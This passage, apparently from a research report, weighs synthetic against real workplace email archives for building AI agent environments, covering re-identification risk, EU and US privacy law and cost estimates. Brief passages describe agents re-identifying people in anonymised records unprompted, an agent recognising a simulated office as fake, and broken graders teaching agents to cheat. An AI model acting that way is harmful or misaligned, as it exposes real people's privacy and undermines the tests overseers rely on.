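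According to Krčo and colleagues, differentially private synthetic text has shown promise in simple settings, but it tends to become less useful as privacy increases, and generating it requires many documents. The last two rows of the AURA table test a different technique, which randomly replaces words in an existing document. At ε = 10, it prevented every identification but destroyed all the measured information. This ε applies to each token separately, so the privacy guarantee for a whole interview is far weaker than ε = 10. These results therefore don't show how good a differentially private email corpus would be.

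A corpus generated by a private model would probably lack the chains of related records that are largely why buyers pay for real archives. A good model could learn how people at the company complain about late invoices, but it shouldn't reproduce one particular complaint along with the ticket, code change and refund that followed. An event log could supply invented chains, with the private model providing only the style.

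### Realistic records make people findable

On its page, Tonic.ai promises buyers that de-identification preserves relationships between people. Those relationships make the archive useful, since an agent can work out who reports to whom and who usually approves a refund. But keeping them also preserves the pattern of connections that Narayanan and Shmatikov used to identify people. When they added and removed connections in simulations, their program identified fewer people but still succeeded on a large scale.

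Consistent stand-ins create the same conflict, because they keep all the clues about a person under one name. The company could give everyone a new name every three months, but then the agent couldn't connect a promise made in March with a complaint in June. An attacker might still connect the two names, because the person would keep writing to the same colleagues.

Rare events are the hardest to disguise, because a dispute that happened only once is easy to recognise. But a simulated company needs accidents, disputes and strange requests, since an archive of routine meetings would be unrealistic and a poor test. Wang and colleagues say they invented PersonaTrace's data partly because language models might be able to identify people in anonymised records.

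An agent working in the archive could also identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave agents 20 invented cases, each with an anonymised source and a second source to compare it with. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of them, although the task didn't ask it to. In a simulated office with web access, an agent might look up the tandem race, find Tom Hale among the winners instead of Ben Frost, and conclude that the office isn't real.

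Cutting off a model's web access would make it harder to identify people in the records, though some models can identify people from memory. In Wen and Li's tests, three models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching. Contracts can also limit what a buyer does with the records, as in Google's promise not to identify anyone in Spirit's data, but they don't make the records anonymous. Whether the records are legally anonymous is a separate question.

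How much detail a company can remove from an archive depends on what the archive is for. Training an agent to process expense reports doesn't require anyone's hobbies or tribunal dates. Testing how an agent handles a harassment complaint may require details that would let colleagues recognise the person who complained, so an invented complaint is probably better for that test.

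## What does the law allow with workplace data?

In the European Union, what the law allows depends mainly on whether the records are personal data, which Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The controller, who decides why and how to use the data, needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and must tell the people concerned. These rules don't apply to anonymous information.

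Under Recital 26 of the regulation, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. These means include looking up the winners of a tandem race, but usually not breaking into a payroll office.

In pseudonymised data, stand-ins replace identifiers, and the information needed to reverse the replacement is kept separately and securely. Anonymous data doesn't relate to anyone identifiable. Neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act defines synthetic data, so a generated email, like a real one, is anonymous only if it doesn't relate to anyone identifiable.

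| Corpus | Does the GDPR apply to making it? | Does it apply to the finished corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | Usually not | Only if it describes real people |
| Generated from real records | Yes, to the company that feeds them to the generator | Only if it reveals something about a real person |
| Pseudonymised archive | Yes | Yes for whoever can reverse the stand-ins; for a buyer, it depends on what the buyer could find out |
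| Archive sold as anonymous | Yes, including the anonymisation itself | Not if the claim is true of everyone in it |

### Invented companies and generated records

An invented employee has no data-protection rights, and her records don't normally become a real person's data just because the two share a name. Borrowing details from real people is riskier. EmailBench's invented mailbox uses the name of a real Enron executive, so a European regulator could well treat it as personal data. The names of open-source contributors in a copied code repository are personal data.

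The writing model can also accidentally include real details, such as a memorised phone number in an invented email signature. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, the developer has to show that people are very unlikely to get personal data out of it, whether on purpose or by accident.

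A company that trains a generator on its own email processes personal data during training, even if every email the generator writes is harmless. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) offer a useful comparison for assessing the output. Suppose a generator trained on Priya's company archive writes about a tester who keeps missing work for a tribunal. To check whether the story comes from Omar's data, the company could retrain the generator without any records about him, including other people's messages that mention him. If only the first version produces the story, it comes from Omar's data and could count against treating the whole corpus as anonymous. If both versions produce it, the generator probably learned it from something more general.

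This is close to the idea behind differential privacy, but it doesn't set a number for how much difference is acceptable. Similarly, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that whether synthetic data is anonymous depends on whether anyone can infer real people's details from it.

### When does a code hide a person?

The most important ruling on pseudonymised data concerns a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should get compensation. It gave each comment a random code, kept the information linking the codes to the commenters, and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions,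 agreed. The SRB argued that the comments weren't personal data once Deloitte had them.

The EU's Court of Justice decided the appeal in September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). It held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which could look up who wrote them. They could be anonymous for Deloitte only if Deloitte could neither undo the safeguards nor identify the writers in any other way, such as by cross-checking with other information.

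The SRB still lost on the main point. When it collected people's comments, it had a duty to tell them who would receive those comments, so whether Deloitte could later identify the commenters made no difference. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). That matters for workplace chat, which is full of opinions about things such as suppliers and deadlines.

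The case applied the EU institutions' own data-protection regulation, whose definitions match the GDPR's. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling helps sellers. The law firm Baker Botts, in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, takes the strict view that data stops being personal only if nobody in the processing chain can re-identify anyone. Another firm, A&O Shearman, in *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, puts more weight on the Court's rejection of the regulators' absolute position.

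That position was recent. Eight months earlier, the EDPB had adopted guidelines under which pseudonymised data remains personal data if someone could use additional information to link it to a person, as SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines* (2025) reports. The board now accepts that whether the data is personal can differ between a sender and a recipient.

Even on the generous reading, a workplace archive is much harder to defend than the SRB's comments. The SRB coded each comment separately and removed duplicates, so the codes didn't show which comments came from the same person. In a workplace archive, consistent stand-ins do show which messages came from the same person.

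The Court also warned that if a later recipient might reasonably be able to identify people, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipient does with it. Deloitte's job was to read the comments and write an assessment, but a company that builds agent environments usually supplies them to AI developers, so it would also have to consider whether those developers could identify anyone.

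### What a seller has to show before calling an archive anonymous

The EDPB's 2026 guidelines are still a draft. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026). They propose three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of details that relates to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a person's record to other data about them.
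- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a person.

Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further. A "record" here means everything in the data known to relate to the same person. If a stand-in connects 5,000 of Priya's emails, they form one record, which is almost certainly unique. A workplace archive with consistent stand-ins will therefore nearly always fail the first criterion, and the seller will have to argue that nobody likely to get the archive could identify anyone in it.

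That argument is hard to make because, under the draft's other advice, the whole dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If a few people remain identifiable, the company has to treat everything as personal data unless it handles their records separately. A de-identification tool that misses 1% of names will not meet that standard in a large archive.

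A buyer's promise not to identify anyone has limited legal value. The Court has held that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it and the risk is therefore insignificant. The EDPB argues that a contractual ban isn't such a prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. A ban can support technical safeguards but can't replace them. The EDPB also warns against relying on a buyer's lack of motive, and expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper. It tells controllers not to call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

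The UK kept the GDPR's basic definitions after leaving the EU. In its 2025 anonymisation guidance, the ICO suggests considering whether a "motivated intruder" could identify people in the data. This is a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, public records and ordinary enquiries but has no special knowledge and doesn't commit crimes. The test works well for published statistics, but an office archive could pass it and still let a former colleague, who knows far more than this intruder, easily identify the people in it.

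### Anonymising is processing too

Anonymising personal data counts as using it under the GDPR, so a company needs a legal ground even to anonymise the data. The European Data Protection Board presumes that the original ground covers anonymisation if it is part of the original activity and serves the same purpose. Stripping names from support tickets to count common complaints might qualify. Selling the tickets to an AI developer is a new purpose, so the company probably needs a separate justification.

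Consent is a weak legal basis for using workplace data. It has to be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer. Employees can also withdraw it. If 40 people in an office of 300 refuse, the company has to remove their messages and everything colleagues wrote about them, which leaves gaps throughout the archive.

That leaves legitimate interest for most companies. The controller has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the effect on the people concerned. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but required the disclosure to be strictly necessary. A company selling real chats would have to explain why synthetic ones wouldn't be enough, and it would have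 no published tests to support its case.

A legitimate interest isn't enough to process sensitive information, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership. The processing also needs one of the exemptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. Office chat regularly contains health data, in messages such as "Off sick today, back Thursday". The EDPB notes that even anonymising a dataset that contains sensitive information requires one of these exemptions.

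### The definition that Brussels may or may not change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have amended the GDPR so that information isn't personal for a company that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Court's warning about resale would then have mattered much less to environment builders.

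The member states did not accept it. On 21 October 2026 they agreed on a position that keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

They did support another of the Commission's ideas, which KIberblick's German news report *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes as a new article allowing controllers to process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. AI developers often rely on this ground already, but its legality is disputed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the position for weakening data protection.

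Neither change is law as of December 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and then has to negotiate with the member states and the Commission. Anyone selling an archive now has to use the existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it.

### California accepts a promise

The United States has no general federal privacy law. More than 20 states have passed laws modelled on a bill first introduced in Washington state in 2019, though Washington itself has never passed one (Kaste, 2026, *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*). Nearly all of these laws exclude people acting as employees. The exception is California, whose consumer privacy act has fully covered employees since January 2023. Workers there can see what a large employer holds about them and tell it not to sell their information.

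The act doesn't apply to deidentified information, meaning information that no one can reasonably link to a particular person or use to infer something about them. For the exemption to apply, the business holding the information must also take reasonable measures to keep it unlinked, commit publicly not to re-identify it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules.

California makes the contract part of the definition of deidentified data, whereas the EDPB treats it as extra support for technical protection. Even in California, a contract doesn't make an identifiable person's data deidentified, because the data must also meet the first part of the definition. But a careful seller there knows which documents to sign, while a European seller has to judge whether each likely recipient could identify each person in the archive.

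### Why the bankruptcy rules missed Spirit's staff

The US Bankruptcy Code restricts a bankrupt company's sale of personal information if the company had told its customers that it wouldn't pass that information on. The sale must either be consistent with that policy or have the court's approval. Before approving it, the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman, hold a hearing and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

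These rules cover only personally identifiable information, which the Code defines as what individuals gave the company to get a product or service for personal, family or household use. A passenger's home address fits that definition, but a pilot's email to a manager doesn't. This probably explains why the ombudsman in the Spirit Airlines case reviewed only the risks to consumers.

The case also sets only a limited precedent, because the flight attendants' union withdrew its objection and the judge never had to rule on it. Experts told Law360, in *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*, that the objection raised novel legal questions. Workers without a union may have nobody to negotiate such terms for them.

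Some lawmakers in Washington state have proposed a Worker Data Privacy Act that would ban sales of workplace records, even de-identified ones (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complains that employers can now treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

A ban would avoid arguments about whether an archive is anonymous. It would also block sales that harm nobody, such as the sale of server error reports with all names removed, unless the final text exempts them.

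### Secrets, copyright and people outside the company

Privacy law covers only personal data, so an archive can comply with it and still be illegal to sell. For example, a spreadsheet of a client's profit margins contains no personal data, but the seller may have signed an agreement to keep it confidential. Companies sign hundreds of these agreements, often with different terms and end dates, and someone has to check them before a sale.

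**Trade secrets.** In the EU and the US, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that sells its own pricing method without binding the buyer to secrecy may lose trade secret protection for it. If the method belongs to a supplier, passing it on could be unlawful.

Copyright usually causes fewer problems for what employees wrote, because the employer normally owns it or has the right to use it. Receiving an email doesn't give a company the copyright in its contents, so the copyright in a 40-page report emailed by a consultant still belongs to the consultant or their firm unless a contract transferred it. Very short messages may be too ordinary for copyright to protect. The legality of training on protected text without permission is still disputed in the US. The EU allows copying for text and data mining if the user has lawful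 access and the owner hasn't opted out, but this doesn't override a confidentiality agreement.

In the US, a company that voluntarily gives an outsider its messages to or from lawyers generally loses the right to keep them out of court, and replacing the names doesn't restore that right. In a corporate bankruptcy, the trustee who wants to raise money from the archive may also have the power to give up this right. Removing all of the legal department's mail is safest, but it also removes some of the company's most interesting disputes.

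Customers, job applicants and employees' relatives who wrote to the company are easy to overlook. They have the same rights as staff under the GDPR, but no works council or union to represent them. They also have less reason to expect the company to sell their messages. An applicant who emailed a CV in 2022 may not know that the company still has it.

### A German firm sells its chats

Suppose a software firm in Leipzig wants to sell three years of internal chats to a Texas company that builds agent environments and licenses them to AI developers. A German contractor will replace every name with a consistent stand-in, and the software firm will keep the originals because it is still in business.

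The chats remain personal data for the firm, since it can compare them with the originals. The contractor works on the firm's instructions, so it has to treat them as personal data too. Before the contractor starts, the firm needs a legal ground for preparing and selling the chats, and has to explain how the sale fits with the purpose it collected them for. It should remove messages about illness, union membership and similar matters, and find an Article 9 exemption to process them until then. Any works council agreement the firm relies on can't lower the GDPR's standards.

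The firm also has to inform its staff before using their data for a new purpose, and its privacy notice from three years ago probably doesn't mention AI companies. Unlike the SRB, the firm can argue that it had no such recipient in mind then, but it still has to inform people now. That includes former employees, whose addresses it may no longer have.

To treat the chats as anonymous, the Texan company has to show that it can't get the originals and can't identify anyone by other means, such as LinkedIn, the firm's website or an agent with web search. It also has to consider its customers, because if ten AI developers license the environment and one of them could reasonably identify an employee, the chats are personal data for that transfer.

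If the argument fails, the Texan buyer holds personal data, but the GDPR may not bind it directly, because the regulation covers a company with no base in the EU only if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. The firm would therefore normally have the buyer sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses for sending personal data abroad, and assess whether US law allows the buyer to honour them. California's rules wouldn't help the employees, because they protect only California residents.

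It is less clear whether the firm needs these clauses if the Texan company can't identify anyone, because the data is then personal when it leaves Leipzig but anonymous when it arrives in Texas. The Court judged the duty to inform from the sender's perspective, but it held that the right perspective depends on the circumstances and didn't decide which one applies to exports. The EDPB writes that a controller must meet all its GDPR obligations for data that is still personal to it. This suggests that the export rules apply, so a cautious firm would use the clauses.

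The firm could avoid exporting the chats by running the agent on its own servers in Leipzig. But if the agent trains there, its weights may retain parts of the chats, and sending the trained model to Texas would raise the question of whether the model itself is anonymous.

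## What do synthetic, real and mixed corpora cost?

Suppose a developer wants a year of email from an invented firm with 100 employees. If each employee sends 20 emails on each of 250 working days, the firm sends

100 × 20 × 250 = 500,000 emails.

An email of about 150 words takes roughly 200 output tokens. Generating each one might also take 2,000 input tokens of context, such as facts from the event log, the sender's persona and earlier messages in the thread. The whole year then takes 100 million output tokens and one billion input tokens.

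OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. The first draft of the year's email therefore costs

- GPT-6 Luna: 1,000 × $0.10 + 100 × $0.50 = $150
- Claude Fable 5.2: 1,000 × $8 + 100 × $40 = $12,000.

Many generators also have a model criticise and revise each draft. Suppose the critic reads the context and the draft and writes 100 tokens of comments, and the reviser reads the context, draft and comments and writes a new email. One round takes 4,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens per email, which costs twice as much as the first draft.

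| | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | $150 | $12,000 |
| Each round of criticism and revision | $300 | $24,000 |
| First draft and two rounds | $750 | $60,000 |

More elaborate revision, such as the critique refinement that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested, costs more still.

Discounts can lower these totals a lot. Both developers halve the price for batches of requests that can wait, although each reply must be generated in a later batch than the email it answers. Anthropic also charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that Fable 5.2 has recently processed. If 1,500 of the 2,000 context tokens were the same in every request, the first draft would cost about $6,150 instead of $12,000.

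Hidden reasoning, however, raises the total because developers normally bill it as output. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens before each email, the first draft costs an extra $250 with Luna or $20,000 with Fable.

Cost estimates like this go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous version, by roughly 80% in July. The same first draft would have cost about $1,600 before the cut and $320 after it.

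### People cost more than tokens

A person needs about 83 hours to check 1% of the emails at a minute each. At $120 an hour, the rate *WorkWorlds* paid its experts, this costs $10,000, or 67 times the price of Luna's first draft.

Reviewing the sample is a good way to catch common faults. An error that appears in 100 of the 500,000 emails has a 63% chance of turning up in the sample. But if two emails contradict each other, the chance that a random 1% sample contains both is about 1 in 10,000. Reviewers would do better to read whole threads and leave contradictions between distant documents to a program that compares the documents with the event log. Zhang and colleagues put a human or automatic check after each stage of SynthCorp. This is cheaper than finding a faulty event after a model has written 300 emails about it.

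Models can do some of the checking. *SynAE* (2026), a set of quality measures for synthetic agent data, estimates that running them with GPT-5.4-mini would cost less than $5 for a dataset of 200 to 260 examples.

Tasks are a larger expense. Barber and Denain's interviewees generally agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, though a complex software engineering task can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. *WorkWorlds* falls within that range, at roughly $1,650 per task. Its experts spent about 110 hours on eight tasks, although some of those hours went to checking grades and building extra environments for an experiment. Running and grading the agents cost about $5,000 more. At the *WorkWorlds* experts' hourly rate, TheAgentCompany's 3,000 person-hours would have cost $360,000.

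Much of this money pays for checking. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests automated judges of computer-use agents, annotators spent 4 hours on each of 850 recorded tasks, and reviewers spent almost 2 more. *APEX-Agents* (2026) used 256 experts with an average of 12.9 years' experience. To check the tasks, experts redid 96 that they had not worked on, starting from scratch, and found a minor fault in 10%. Each attempt took 1.37 hours on average, so at $120 an hour the check would have cost nearly $16,000.

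The cost of human work on these tasks depends heavily on the hourly rate. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that having one person attempt each of its 110 tasks would cost $4,950, at three hours per task and $15 an hour. With an expert at $120 an hour, the same work would cost $39,600. The lower rate may be enough to pay someone to organise public information in a spreadsheet, but probably not to judge a drug company's stability report.

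Code can replace some of this labour. Gruenbaum and colleagues wrote question templates that a program fills in for each invented company and answers from that company's records. This works for questions such as how large the biggest open deal is, but a program can't compute whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful.

### Applications and the total bill

The agent also needs working applications. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that an imitation website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A developer pays once and can reuse the site for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of something as complex as Slack costs around $300,000.

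At the other extreme, *EnvScaler* (2026) generates a simple environment with tools for about $1 in model fees, and each starting scenario for another $0.06. An agent can learn to call tools in such an environment, but a copy of Slack costs far more because it also has to reproduce years of features and odd behaviour. Using free software such as GitLab avoids most of that expense if the agent doesn't need to learn a particular commercial product.

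The table adds up a possible budget for the invented company, including an assumed 40 to 200 hours to design it at $120 an hour.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Email with two rounds of revision | $750 | $60,000 |
| Company design | $4,800 | $24,000 |
| Applications (free software, or a Slack copy and three websites) | $0 | $360,000 |
| 100 tasks | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Review of 1% of the email, at $15 or $120 an hour | $1,250 | $10,000 |
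| Total | $26,800 | $654,000 |

Email accounts for about 3% of the low total and 9% of the high one. It could be the largest item for someone who uses the expensive model, free applications and only a few tasks. The budget leaves out chats, documents and code. It also leaves out the engineers who build the generator, and they could easily cost more than the text.

### What a real archive costs

A real archive can be fairly cheap to buy. Failed start-ups received $10,000 to $100,000 each in nearly 100 sales through SimpleClosure, according to TechSpot. Spirit's far larger archive, however, sold for $10 million. There seem to be no published prices for de-identifying an archive, independent assessment of the result or legal review, so the figures below are only illustrations.

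Using a model to de-identify a real archive of the same size, 500,000 emails, would also cost somewhere between $150 and $12,000 in model fees. The model would read each email with 2,000 tokens of context and write out a de-identified version, which uses about as many tokens as the first draft above.

The costs differ in checking. If each email has five identifying mentions, a tool that misses 1% of them leaves 25,000 in this archive. Checking 1% of the emails would be enough to estimate how common such misses are, but would find only about 250 of them. Checking a sample is acceptable for a synthetic corpus, where an odd sentence harms nobody, but each missed name in a real archive could expose a real person. Having someone spend a minute reading each email would take about 8,300 hours, or $1 million at $120 an hour, and readers would still overlook some clues.

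The cost of legal review depends more on the company's history than on the number of emails. Reviewing 300 confidentiality agreements at half an hour each would alone cost $60,000, assuming a lawyer charges $400 an hour. An independent assessor needs time to attack the data as well as read about the process, and may have to repeat the work if the seller changes anything.

Security costs continue for as long as the buyer keeps the archive. An agent that runs on a commercial model sends the emails it reads to that model's developer. Anthropic by default keeps data from Claude Fable 5.2 for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some customers can get an exemption. Keeping the processing in one region adds 10% to the price of many current Anthropic and OpenAI models.

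The risk of a leak is the hardest cost to estimate. A 2% chance per year of a leak that costs $5 million is an expected cost of $100,000 a year, but the 2% and the $5 million are both guesses, and the people in the emails would bear some of the harm. If a synthetic corpus leaks, the main loss is usually its value as a test, because future models may train on it. The developer can then generate another company.

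An archive also comes without tasks or graders, which are the largest costs of a synthetic corpus, so the buyer still has to pay for them. The archive can make tasks easier to write, because its records show what people did and how it turned out.

### What a mixed corpus buys

PharmaCo, the simulated drug company in *WorkWorlds*, keeps the structure of a real one. A company donated its records, and the researchers de-identified and rewrote them so that none matched a real product, filing or person. Two experts then turned real events at the company into eight tasks and based the grading on what happened.

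An experiment with PharmaCo tested how irrelevant files affect agents' performance. In one condition, agents could see everything an employee in the same job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files. In the other, they got only the files an expert had chosen for the task, usually about nine. Agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria with the full set and 76.7% with the chosen files. They found the necessary evidence less often in the full set (72.8% against 90.4%), but once they had found it, they did about equally well in both conditions.

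The background files also widened the gap between the agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 7.7 percentage points with the chosen files and by 14.2 with the full set, probably because it was better at searching. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only eight tasks from one company. Still, the result is a good reason to pay for dull records, which are among the cheapest things a model can write.

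A cheaper option is to take only the tasks from real work. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) collected descriptions of people's real workflows through a questionnaire, then placed 388 tasks in constructed workspaces. This avoids buying anyone's files, but people may describe how a job should go and leave out problems such as a wrong attachment or repeated reminders. EmailBench similarly borrows themes from Enron but not the emails.

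In *DRBench* (2025), GPT-4o extracts public facts from websites, adapts them to an invented company, and hides them among distracting material in about ten files. The paper reports a cost of $1.50 to $3.50 per task, including the agent's attempt, although its token counts and prices imply no more than $1.65. Both figures cover only model fees.

Combining real code with invented colleagues is good value if the test concerns programming. The code is free and already has a history, so the developer pays mainly to create the colleagues. However, a model may recognise the project from its training data.

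Real statistics can also guide the design of an invented company without any real text. Gruenbaum and colleagues scored their generated companies against targets from their employer's operational data and published sources. Over successive revisions, the average score across 23 companies rose from 61.8 to 97.0, and the share of records that an automated detector flagged as synthetic fell from 55.2% to zero. They used the scores and the detector to guide those revisions, so the results show that the revised generator passes these checks, but a new detector might still find faults.

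Real documents can also serve as examples for the generator. Ten real emails of 200 tokens each would double the context, adding $8,000 to Fable's first draft if every request used different examples. Using the same ten each time would add about $200, because repeated input is billed at the discounted price, but it would make the corpus more repetitive. The developer would still need the right to use the emails.

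### Choosing a route

Synthetic records suit a public benchmark best, supplemented by public code where the tasks need it, because other researchers have to be able to inspect the files, rerun the agents and find mistakes in the answers. Real workplace data rarely allows this, because nobody can withdraw a published archive once readers start identifying the people in it. Flynt also cites legal limits on redistributing real corpora as a reason for generating a synthetic one. Even *WorkWorlds*, which uses donated and rewritten records, released its software with a fictional company instead of PharmaCo. A public benchmark will eventually end up in training data, so it helps if its makers can cheaply generate a new company.

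A private safety test is a better use for a mixed corpus. It needs relatively few scenarios, so its designers can spend thousands of dollars on each one. They could take the staff structure, the volume of mail and the ordinary work from a real company, then invent the people and the situations that might lead the agent to misbehave. A company could also test an agent on its own archive. It would not have to buy the data, but it would still have to protect its staff. However, outsiders have to take the results of a private test largely on trust. If a developer reports that its agent leaked nothing in a secret archive, nobody else can check whether the agent had a believable opportunity to leak something. Giving an independent evaluator supervised access would help, but it would add to the cost.

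The price per task matters most in large-scale training because it needs so many tasks. At the prices Barber and Denain report, 10,000 tasks cost $2 million to $20 million, and exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Some of those tasks will be useless, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted the model to solve a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

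Buying the cheapest tasks can cost more overall. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one attempt at a difficult task costs about $1.50, based on 100,000 tokens at the public price of the model Grok 4. At that price, 300 attempts cost $450, and Mechanize expected the compute for each task to reach a few thousand dollars within a year. A $200 task with a broken grader could therefore waste compute worth many times its price. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and a developer's own computing costs are probably lower than the public price. Even at a lower cost, a broken grader is a problem because it can also teach the agent to cheat.

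Synthetic companies are therefore the sensible source for most training data, as long as the developer spends enough on graders. Real archives are worth adding if agents learn something from them that they don't learn from synthetic ones. A developer can test this before buying more real archives by training one agent on synthetic tasks and another on a mix of synthetic and real tasks that costs the same, then comparing them on real work that neither has seen.
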